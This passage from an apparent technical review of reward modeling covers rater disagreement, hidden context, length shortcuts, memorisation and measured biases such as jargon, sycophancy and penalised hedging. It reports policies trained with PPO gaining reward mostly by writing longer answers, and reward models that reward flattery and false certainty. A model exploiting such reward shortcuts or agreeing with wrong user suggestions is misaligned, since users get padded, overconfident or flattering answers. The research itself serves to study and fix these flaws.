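In the five-voter crowd, two randomly chosen people agree on 60 per cent of pairs, even though nobody makes a mistake. That is close to the 65 per cent or so that Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give as typical for annotators choosing between two answers. But as with the InstructGPT contractors, we can't tell mistakes from differences of opinion by the agreement rate alone, so evidence about the raters' reasons has to come from the answers themselves.

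Zhang and colleagues often linked disagreements between raters to verbosity, but they also found that about a fifth of the disputed pairs involved a request with more than one sensible reading. One user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the chatbot introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other, it displayed a command prompt. A rater who expected a description would disagree with one who wanted to type in commands, even if both read the answers carefully.

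Standard reward models don't detect such splits. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a pair's two scores was smaller when raters strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random divided pair has a smaller gap than a random undivided one. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets, even when trained on every individual vote instead of the majority verdict, so their gaps were generally no smaller for divided pairs.

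Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, looked for the reasons behind votes in the chatbot arena LMArena (now Arena). They selected 10,794 comparisons on creative or everyday questions that did not require technical accuracy, excluding those where the voter had marked both answers as bad. Voters had picked a winner in 78.8 per cent of them. But when two annotators re-examined 50 of the comparisons, they considered both answers acceptable in more than 92 per cent of cases, so most of the votes were apparently choices between two decent answers.

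The team then gave GPT-4o each question with its two answers and asked for criteria that might lead someone to prefer each one. This produced 95,511 distinct criteria, about half of them on content and a quarter on style. If voters shared a standard, the criteria that favoured winners should differ from those that favoured losers. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the criteria into two groups by meaning, then compared those groups with the actual split between criteria favouring winners and criteria favouring losers. The match was no better than chance, with an Adjusted Rand Index of 0.001 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also found no clear split when they inspected the criteria by hand. For instance, some voters preferred long, detailed answers, while others preferred short, direct ones.

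The large number of comparisons makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Nobody asked the voters for their reasons, and GPT-4o had to supply criteria for both answers whether or not any voter had used them. An algorithm that sorts statements by meaning is also likely to group them by subject, such as style or content, so it could miss a moderate tendency for some criteria to win more often. The manual inspection is more convincing evidence for a narrower claim, that the same criterion counts for an answer in some comparisons and against it in others.

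Seven existing reward models did poorly when Jia and colleagues tested them on these votes. The best model predicted 68.7 per cent of the winners on average across two test sets, but scored 84.1 per cent on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark that puts more weight on correctness. The lower score is consistent with voters having different reasons, although near-ties between decent answers are hard to predict anyway.

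### When the person who asks also votes

So far, the mix of voters has been the same for every question, but in an arena it varies because users write the questions themselves and then vote on the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this problem with the tools statisticians use for medical trials. The question and its two answers are the treatment, and the vote is the outcome. A reward model has to predict how people would have voted under a different treatment, that is, on texts they never saw.

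For votes to support such predictions, whatever influences people's votes must not, among other things, also influence which texts they see, and every combination of texts must have some chance of appearing. If a company assigned questions to raters at random, the average for every kind of question would cover the whole population, though raters could still differ and the average could still serve some groups badly.

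When people write their own questions, the first condition fails. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a medical chatbot used by doctors and the general public. Doctors ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to prefer such detailed answers. In the data, technical answers then win on technical questions, but only among doctors. A patient who asks the same question may get an answer that suits a doctor. The rater's expertise is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Reddit votes may have a similar problem, because users choose which forums to read.

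A model can account for a recorded confounder only if the data contain enough variety. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset expanded by Siththaranjan and colleagues. In one part of the original dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, mostly to ordinary requests, and in the other they chose the less harmful answer, mostly to questions designed to provoke bad behaviour. The expanded version adds labels for the opposite combinations, such as which answer to a dangerous request is more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the rater's goal matched the type of question in training, and gave every model the goal as an input.

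The plain model received the goal along with the text. The adversarial model, the most elaborate, used a separate scoring component for each goal, and training penalised it if its internal representation of the text revealed the rater's goal.

| Training pairs in which goal and question type match | Plain model, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched test pairs | Adversarial model, matched test pairs |
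|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

When the rater's goal and the question type always matched in training, neither model did much better than chance on mismatched pairs, although both were given the goal. Their training data offered no way to separate the effect of a rater wanting harmless answers from the effect of a question inviting harmful ones. The adversarial design helped when 10 per cent of the training pairs were mismatched, but not when none were. A routine test on matched pairs would have missed the failure, because accuracy on those pairs was at its highest.

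The drop looks modest because accuracy on mismatched pairs was never high. GPT-3.5 supplied the labels for those pairs, and it agreed with human raters only 63 per cent of the time when both judged by the same goal. Even so, the result shows that recording a criterion is not enough if each criterion appears with only one kind of question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking raters for their reasons and deliberately collecting votes on pairs that break these correlations.

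### Predicting a range of scores

Often nobody has recorded the criterion, and going back to ask is impossible. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for this situation. Instead of a single score, the model predicts a range of scores for each answer, to reflect how its worth varies with the hidden context. In the simpler of their two versions, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model learns both from the votes:

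P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as σ in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the long kettle answer has a mean of 1.2 and the other has a mean of 0.4. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the long answer's predicted share of the votes is 87 per cent. If the long answer's standard deviation rises to 3 because people disagree about it, the predicted share falls to 60 per cent. The other version divides the scale into ten fixed values and learns a probability for each.

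A 60 per cent vote could also come from a narrow range of raters' scores and a small gap between the two answers' mean scores. The model can distinguish these cases only by using votes that compare the answer, or similar ones, with other opponents, because a divisive answer gets close to half the votes against almost any other answer.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data, with numbers from 0 to 1 in place of answers. A number below 0.8 was worth its own value to every rater. A number of 0.8 or more was worth double its value to half the raters and nothing to the other half. On average, 0.9 is worth 0.9, but it has the same Borda count as 0.4. The ordinary model's scores followed Borda count closely, as the theorem predicts. The distributional model correctly gave wide ranges to the numbers above 0.8.

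The next experiment used HH-RLHF, where mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness labels turns the rater's goal into hidden context. Hidden context lowers r², the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. In the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The ten-value version showed the same pattern, with 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So the method detected that information was missing but did not identify it.

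The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and checked how well the model predicted which answers raters found more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
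|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, mixed labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-value version, mixed labels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value version, mixed labels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the model's score distribution, so it penalises answers that look good by one criterion and terrible by another. With this score, the distributional model preferred harmful answers about half as often as the standard model did, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. With its average score, it preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring.

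The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs according to the opposite goal, because otherwise the type of question would have revealed the rater's goal. The results show that the method can find a sharp conflict between two goals when the question doesn't reveal the rater's goal, but ordinary disagreement between raters is less clear-cut.

Zhang and colleagues tested the version with means and standard deviations on real disagreement. Its AUROC for spotting divided pairs was 0.549 on one dataset and 0.573 on the other, slightly better than the Bradley–Terry models, but it predicted individual votes far less accurately. When they also trained it on ties and on how strongly each rater preferred an answer, it regained the lost accuracy and its AUROC rose to 0.615 and 0.582. A model trained on the individual 1-to-5 ratings in the second dataset reached 0.648. All of these models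 would still miss many divided pairs or wrongly flag many others.

Pitis and colleagues object that even a model that predicted the range of scores perfectly would not help a developer choose an answer for a particular person. If a technical medical answer gets a wide range of scores, the developer learns that people disagree about it, but not that doctors like it and patients don't. They built a dataset of pairs in which the better answer depends entirely on a stated context, and every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference. Without the context, there is no correct choice to predict. They conclude that models should receive the context explicitly.

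The method also doesn't record which raters like which answers. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that it estimates each answer's range separately. If half the raters love one answer and half love another, the ranges are the same whether these are the same people or opposite camps. They consider this unimportant for single chatbot replies, but it matters for tasks with several steps, where a system without this information could favour the same group every time.

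Predicting a range of scores also doesn't remove the incentive to use length. In the five-voter crowd, every kind of voter picks the longer answer more often, so a distributional model that relied on word count would still give longer answers higher mean scores. Its wide ranges would show that the voters disagree, but not that the means depend on length.

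## How training comes to favour a shortcut

In the five-voter crowd, adding up all five attributes predicts votes only slightly better than counting words, so training could lead a network to either rule. Two studies have examined this closely on preference data. One tracked a model's confidence on each pair over repeated passes through the data, and the other compared models trained on a given pair with models not trained on it.

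### Which pairs a model ranks with confidence

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with seven billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and Stack's labels come from upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers to each request, and the label depends on what the model was told to do, such as write something unhelpful.

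| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

In WebGPT, labelers preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet length accounted for roughly half of the variation in the reward model's scores, based on correlations from sets of eight answers to the same question.

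To find out how this arises, the researchers trained each model for five epochs, or passes through the data. From the second epoch on, they recorded the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score for every training pair. They averaged each pair's gaps across these epochs and called the result the model's confidence. A large positive value means the model ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin, and a large negative value means it ranked the pair incorrectly by a wide margin.

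Most pairs had a confidence near zero, meaning the model scored the two answers almost equally even after seeing the pair several times. The researchers then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that the share in which labelers had preferred the longer answer rose steadily with confidence. Labelers had usually preferred the longer answer when the model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong, so in both cases the model was usually giving the longer answer the higher score.

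The model's confident mistakes are stronger evidence that it relies on length than its confident correct predictions are. A model that judged quality accurately could also be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer won, because longer answers may often deserve to win. But there would be no reason for most of its confident mistakes to favour the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues concluded that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the winner, may dominate training. This is an inference, because they averaged over epochs and did not record which pairs the model learned first. They also retrained the models on low-confidence pairs, about half the data. The correlation with length fell to 0.31 on Stack but stayed at 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, so the easy pairs cannot be the only source of the length preference.

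### What balancing the data achieved

To remove the imbalance, the researchers discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. This eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack. On WebGPT, the balanced model predicted labels only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little apart from length, though the balanced model also had less data to learn from. The balanced Stack model was still 61.9 per cent accurate, so it must have learned something other than length.

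On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues took this as a sign that the length bias is hard to eliminate. But the correlation can't distinguish a bias towards length from a preference for useful detail, which would also tend to give longer answers higher scores.

Adding pairs worked better than removing them. The researchers took the losing answer to a question, paired it with an answer to a different question, and labelled the on-topic answer as the winner. The label in these pairs depends on relevance, regardless of length. Adding 25 per cent more data of this kind reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

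A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, was only a little more accurate. A model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), probably because refusals are short and usually harmless. Whether a reward model scores longer answers higher or lower therefore depends on the data.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

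reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length L, which is 156 tokens (words or parts of words) for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies were trained on this reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared the trained policies' answers with those of the starting model. The table shows how often each method beat the starting model.

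| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the trained reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this test, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons was no more useful than a word counter. Any preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can explain at most part of this result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on the length formula did, but won only about half the time. Training on the formula must therefore have changed the answers in some other way too. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive,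 but they did not test this directly.

When answers of similar length were compared before and after ordinary PPO training, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The rest of the gain came from writing longer answers.

### Measuring what a reward model memorises

Confidence on training pairs mixes two things. A model may rank a pair correctly because it has learned a rule that applies to the pair, or because it has memorised the pair itself. Verhoeven and colleagues separated these with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each pair it is

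average P(chosen preferred) among models that trained on the pair − average P(chosen preferred) among models that did not

Suppose the long answer won in the kettle pair. Models that never saw the pair give that answer an 85 per cent chance of winning, and models trained on it give 95 per cent. Memorisation is only 0.10, because the general rule already produced the right ranking. Now suppose the short answer won. Models that never saw the pair give it a 15 per cent chance, and models trained on the pair give 80 per cent. Memorisation is 0.65, because the models could learn this result only from the pair itself.

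The researchers trained 25 models on different subsets of each dataset, so that 20 models trained on any given pair and the other five never saw it. They kept all of a user's pairs together, because a model might otherwise learn a person's tastes from one conversation and apply them to another. The models had one billion parameters. Accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one epoch, but the researchers trained the models for three because they wanted to observe memorisation.

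Both datasets record who gave each preference. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, who scored answers from 1 to 100. The answers to a user's opening message could come from any of 21 chatbots. In the English part of the Community dataset, about 770 users picked the best of four answers from a single chatbot, yielding about 137,000 pairs.

Verhoeven and colleagues annotated each answer with 84 features, mostly using language models and other automatic classifiers. Of these, 28 concern emotion, 23 the kind of conversational move being made, and 16 behaviours such as complying or refusing. Nine cover length and complexity, four politeness, three sycophancy, and one how far the chatbot presents itself as human. The researchers also included the datasets' information about users, chatbots and strength of preference. They trained a small network to predict the reward models' performance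 on each pair from the differences between its two answers. The table gives R², the share of variation in performance that this network explained.

| Predicted quantity | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the pair was in the training data | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Performance when the pair was unseen | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

A fairly short list of features explains much, but far from all, of the reward models' behaviour. The researchers estimated each feature's contribution using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The results describe associations and do not prove that a feature caused the behaviour.

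### Clear-cut pairs, familiar authors and long answers

The models fit a training pair much better when the user strongly preferred the chosen answer. The strength of this preference, called the margin, mattered about three times as much for training pairs as for unseen pairs in PRISM, and about twice as much in Community. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memory, because they would rather a model learned general rules for the obvious cases and memorised the subtle or contested ones.

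The researchers attribute the effect to the Bradley–Terry loss, which a model can keep reducing by widening the score gaps on pairs it already ranks correctly. Their experiment did not isolate this mechanism. For PRISM, they had also built the user's margin into the loss, which could have produced some of the effect. The Community loss had no margin term, and they estimated the margin there from cases in which several users had answered the same prompt.

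These clear-cut pairs, which a person found easy to judge, also differ from the easy pairs in Singhal and colleagues' earlier study, where "easy" means that the model ranks them with confidence.

The models also memorised details of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models were not given this information but could infer it from the style. They generally favoured the same chatbots as the users did, and when users preferred an answer from a less popular chatbot, the models predicted this poorly unless they had trained on that pair. They were using the chatbot's style as a substitute for the quality of the answer.

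In Community, where one chatbot wrote all the responses, the equivalent shortcut was the rater's background. Reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. But unlike the other users, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised traits of this wave. Because education and wave overlap almost completely, the data cannot rule out that the less educated users had different preferences.

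The models relied on simpler features, length and complexity, about twice as much on unseen pairs as on pairs in the training data. A model could usually rank a pair correctly without having seen it if the longer or more complex answer had won, but usually had to memorise the result if the simpler answer had won. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some in which the winning answer was a single word.

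Compliance followed the same pattern. The models readily predicted that a compliant answer would beat a refusal, but they did badly when the refusal had won. Surprisingly, sycophancy explained little. The models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the winning answer accepted the user's framing without question, so they had not learned to reward this form of agreement as much as the raters did.

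A developer who looks only at training pairs will miss much of the reward model's reliance on length. The model has memorised the pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, so it ranks them correctly, but it still favours the longer answer on new questions.

To check the effect of scale, Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model. It memorised slightly more but did not do much better on unseen pairs, and the same groups of features predicted memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters. The estimates for single pairs are also rough, because only five of the original models were trained without any given pair.

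### Why an easily read feature gains weight early

Neither study recorded how the weight on length changed from step to step, but the loss could make it grow quickly. Suppose a reward model for the five-voter crowd scores answers by a weighted sum of the five attributes and length. The model measures all six perfectly, on the same scale, and every weight starts at zero. All answers then have the same score, so the model gives each answer in a pair a 0.5 probability of winning. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average amount by which winners exceed losers on that quantity.

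The average excess is 0.16 standard deviations for accuracy, because only a fifth of the voters care about it, and 0.32 for length, because every voter's choices correlate with length. Length therefore gains weight twice as fast as any of the criteria people used.

With unlimited fresh votes, training would eventually bring the weight on length back to zero, since the five attributes account for everything that length predicts. But this happens slowly, because the attributes and length rise together and the data therefore contain little information about which of them affects the votes. In an approximation that treats the weights as small, a weight on length that peaks at step 100 falls to half its peak at about step 540.

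Developers rarely train long enough to rely on such a correction. Singhal and colleagues usually stopped after one or two epochs, when accuracy on unseen pairs stopped rising. More passes over the training pairs might not help, because the model can reduce its loss by memorising them.

The example assumes that accuracy is as easy to measure as length. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, the intended feature was right 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The network relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce it.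 Length is far easier to extract than factual accuracy, so a reward model may favour it for the same reason, but this is an inference because the experiments did not involve reward models.

There is more direct evidence that reward models learn most from pairs with obvious differences. The size of a training step depends partly on how wrong the model is, but Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, point out that it also depends on how different the two answers look to the network. For the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score,

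size of the step = (1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) × distance between the two representations

Two copies of the long kettle answer might be identical except that one wrongly calls limescale a kind of rust. Their representations may be almost the same, so the pair produces a very small step even if the model ranks the two answers wrongly. A pair of answers with 30 and 300 words is likely to produce a much larger step.

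Xie and colleagues confirmed that, among pairs on which a model was about equally wrong, training steps were larger when the two responses' representations were further apart. On the original RewardBench, pairs from the reasoning category were the closest together and produced the smallest steps. When the researchers adjusted the loss to offset this effect, accuracy on reasoning rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in four experiments, which is good evidence that the imbalance had been limiting the models' accuracy. They did not measure how much of the distance comes from differences in length.

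Once a shortcut ranks most pairs correctly, it can also slow the learning of anything else. The first factor in the formula shrinks as the model becomes confident, so those pairs change the model little from then on. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this can happen in a small network. The correct label depended on whether two inputs matched, so neither input was informative alone, while a third input agreed with the label in nearly every example. The network learned the third input exponentially fast, and its progress on the intended rule then stalled. The trained network was almost always right when the shortcut agreed with the label and almost always wrong when it did not. The same amount of data would have been enough to learn the intended rule if the shortcut had been absent.

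The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. Exceptions were far more common in WebGPT, where the shorter answer won 44 per cent of the time. When exceptions remain common, networks may still learn the intended rule. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on similar artificial tasks with unlimited fresh examples. Simpler shortcuts delayed the intended rule for longer, but the networks eventually learned it even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99 per cent of the time. They also kept the shortcut in their internal representations. In some tasks the networks learned both at once, so training does not always begin with a separate shortcut phase.

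*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) also found, on ordinary text, that language models more easily learned examples containing words that often occurred with a particular label, and that these words then had an outsized influence on predictions.

### Why noisy labels help a shortcut survive

Training replaces a shortcut with the intended rule only if doing so reduces the loss, and label noise makes that reduction smaller. Suppose annotators always prefer the more complete answer, which is also the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs. Without noise, the intended rule matches every label and a preference for length matches 80 per cent. If a random 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, those figures fall to 70 and 62 per cent, so the intended rule's advantage shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8.

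| | Correct labels | 30% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predicted by completeness | 100% | 70% |
| Labels predicted by length | 80% | 62% |
| Advantage of completeness | 20 points | 8 points |
| Share of length's errors caused by wrong labels | 0% | 63% |

If the labels were correct, every pair that the length rule gets wrong would be evidence for completeness, but with noisy labels almost two-thirds of those pairs are rater mistakes, and fitting them teaches the model the wrong thing. Completeness is still the better rule, but a model needs more data to learn this, and the remaining advantage may disappear if completeness is hard for the model to measure.

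This calculation uses an invented dataset. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Verhoeven and colleagues varied the amount of label noise, so they did not measure its effect on the shortcut.

Label noise can do more harm if the shortcut also predicts the raters' mistakes. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) analyse a simple model of this kind in *Freeze then Train*, where noisier labels shift weight from the intended feature to the spurious one. Preference data would resemble this model if tired raters tended to pick the longer answer without reading either.

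Pooling votes given for different reasons has a similar effect to random error, because accuracy predicts the choices of the other four kinds of kettle voter no better than chance. If the short answer wins, a model that relies on length can memorise the result without learning anything about limescale, whether the voter noticed the mistake about rust or clicked the wrong button.

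## The shortcuts found in reward models, and what policies do with them

Accuracy on held-out pairs does not show which features a reward model uses, because a shortcut also predicts the labels on those pairs. Researchers have to test for shortcuts separately, and the results depend on the method. The same model can seem to favour long answers in one test and penalise them in another.

### How to tell whether a score depends on a feature

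The easiest way to look for shortcuts is to score many answers with the reward model and check whether the scores rise with some feature. Most of the early evidence on length came from such correlations, which cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the useful detail that longer answers often contain.

Regression can adjust for such detail only if somebody has measured it, and it fails when two features nearly always occur together. A regression that predicts people's votes describes the data, so studying the model itself requires a regression that predicts the model's scores.

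In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to predict whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The odds that the correct label was "contradiction" were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Yet neither model's predictions changed appreciably when the researchers edited out such wording and kept the meaning. BERT relied on three other patterns that RoBERTa did not use. So a pattern that predicts the labels in a preference dataset is only a possible shortcut in a reward model trained on it.

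Researchers can test a reward model directly with counterfactual pairs. To test for length, they pad the short kettle answer with words that add no information and score both versions. If the padded one scores higher, the padding caused the increase. Changing only one thing is difficult because language models usually do the rewriting, and they tend to correct grammar and adjust the tone as well. One remedy is to rewrite twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and to compare the two rewrites, since both have been through the same process. This helps with accidental changes but not with unavoidable ones, such as removing facts to make an answer vaguer.

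Reward models can be sensitive to crude edits. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the model preferred an answer saying that the Declaration of Independence was signed on 2 August 1776 to one saying "July 4, 1776". Its preference flipped when the researchers added a sentence to each answer, calling the first possibly misleading and the second helpful and safe.

A counterfactual test shows that a feature, such as a list, affects the score, but the effect may be legitimate, since people may like lists too. To check, the researcher needs either human judgements of the same pairs or questions with a known correct answer. The two main recent studies of bias in reward models each use one of these methods.

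### Five exaggerated features

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o exaggerated the feature in an answer, then rewrote the result to remove it. In their jargon example, a plain remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the majority vote determined which version was preferred.

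The researchers ran the same pairs through four reward models, all trained on a popular collection of preference data called Skywork, and calculated two figures for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the model scores the exaggerated version higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree

The models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60 per cent of cases and disagreed with people in 39.4 per cent. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

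Skew alone can overstate or understate a bias. The models were most skewed towards structured answers, choosing them 89.5 per cent of the time, but people usually chose them too, and miscalibration was only about 15 per cent. With sycophancy, the models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on roughly 40 per cent of pairs. If people prefer flattery in 50 pairs out of 100 and a model prefers it in 50 pairs chosen at random, the rates match but the two disagree on about half the pairs.

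The miscalibration measure also has a weakness. Participants could call a pair a tie, but the researchers count a tie as a disagreement whenever the model scores the exaggerated version higher. Reward models almost never give two different texts exactly the same score, so some of the 39.4 per cent may come from pairs where people had no preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with preference in these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people mildly disliked the features that the model rewarded.

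To look for the source, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. Structured answers had won 65.5 per cent of the time against unstructured ones, and answers with jargon had won 54.4 per cent of the time against answers without it. The imbalance for jargon is small, given how badly the models went wrong on it. Training may have amplified it, as would happen if models memorise the exceptions to a simple rule and apply the rule everywhere else. But people may also have judged jargon more harshly in the experiment than they would in ordinary answers, because a feature is easier to notice when the two answers differ in little else.

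The proposed fix adds counterfactual pairs to the training data. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to exaggerate it, and still labelled that answer the loser. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, reduced average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent and the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

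| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The method made results slightly worse for two features, structure and sycophancy. In the added pairs, the exaggerated version always loses, so the model learns to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. That helps if the model liked the feature far too much. But the models had already chosen the exaggerated version as often as people did for structure, and less often for sycophancy, so the penalty moved them away from human judgement.

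### What persists in newer models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, mostly on questions with a correct answer, which avoids disputes about what people should prefer. Four of the models are recent, and three of those are from the Skywork family, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The fifth is an older model based on the DeBERTa network.

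To test for length bias, the researchers used school maths problems and prepared a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not it is padded. The DeBERTa model could not tell right from wrong when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias, sometimes preferring a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

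A correlation between score and length would have been misleading here. The leading Skywork model's scores rise with length on RewardBench 2 (correlation 0.27), although it is one of the models that penalise padding in the maths test. Both results can be true because the texts differ, and longer answers in a varied benchmark may be better on average.

All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. A wrong answer should score higher when it includes "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", but every model scored it lower. When the researchers added the phrase to correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

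To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to each question. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so a model that ignored the user would agree with every right suggestion and no wrong ones.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
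| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The Allen AI model almost always accepts a correct suggestion from the user, but when the user suggests a wrong answer, it abandons its own correct answer more than half the time. This is only one form of sycophancy, and the test does not cover flattery or emotional support.

Two of the biases were new for reward models. The first was sensitivity to the order of options in a multiple-choice question. Moving the correct answer to a different position changed how often the models chose it, with deviations of 2 to 28 per cent. The second concerned style. The researchers used ten language models to estimate the probability of each of 4,800 answers, then calculated how much higher each model's estimate was than those of the other nine. An answer to which Llama assigns an unusually high probability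 presumably reads like Llama's own writing. All five reward models' scores correlated with this measure, but only at about 0.1 on average. For particular pairings of reward model and language model, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Style measured this way cannot be fully separated from content, so this is weaker evidence than the tests with controlled edits.

### Removing a bias from inside the model

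Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct answers to the same questions, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from every answer's representation:

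corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If h were (3, 4) and the hedging direction were (1, 0), the corrected h would be (0, 4), and the score could no longer depend on the first number.

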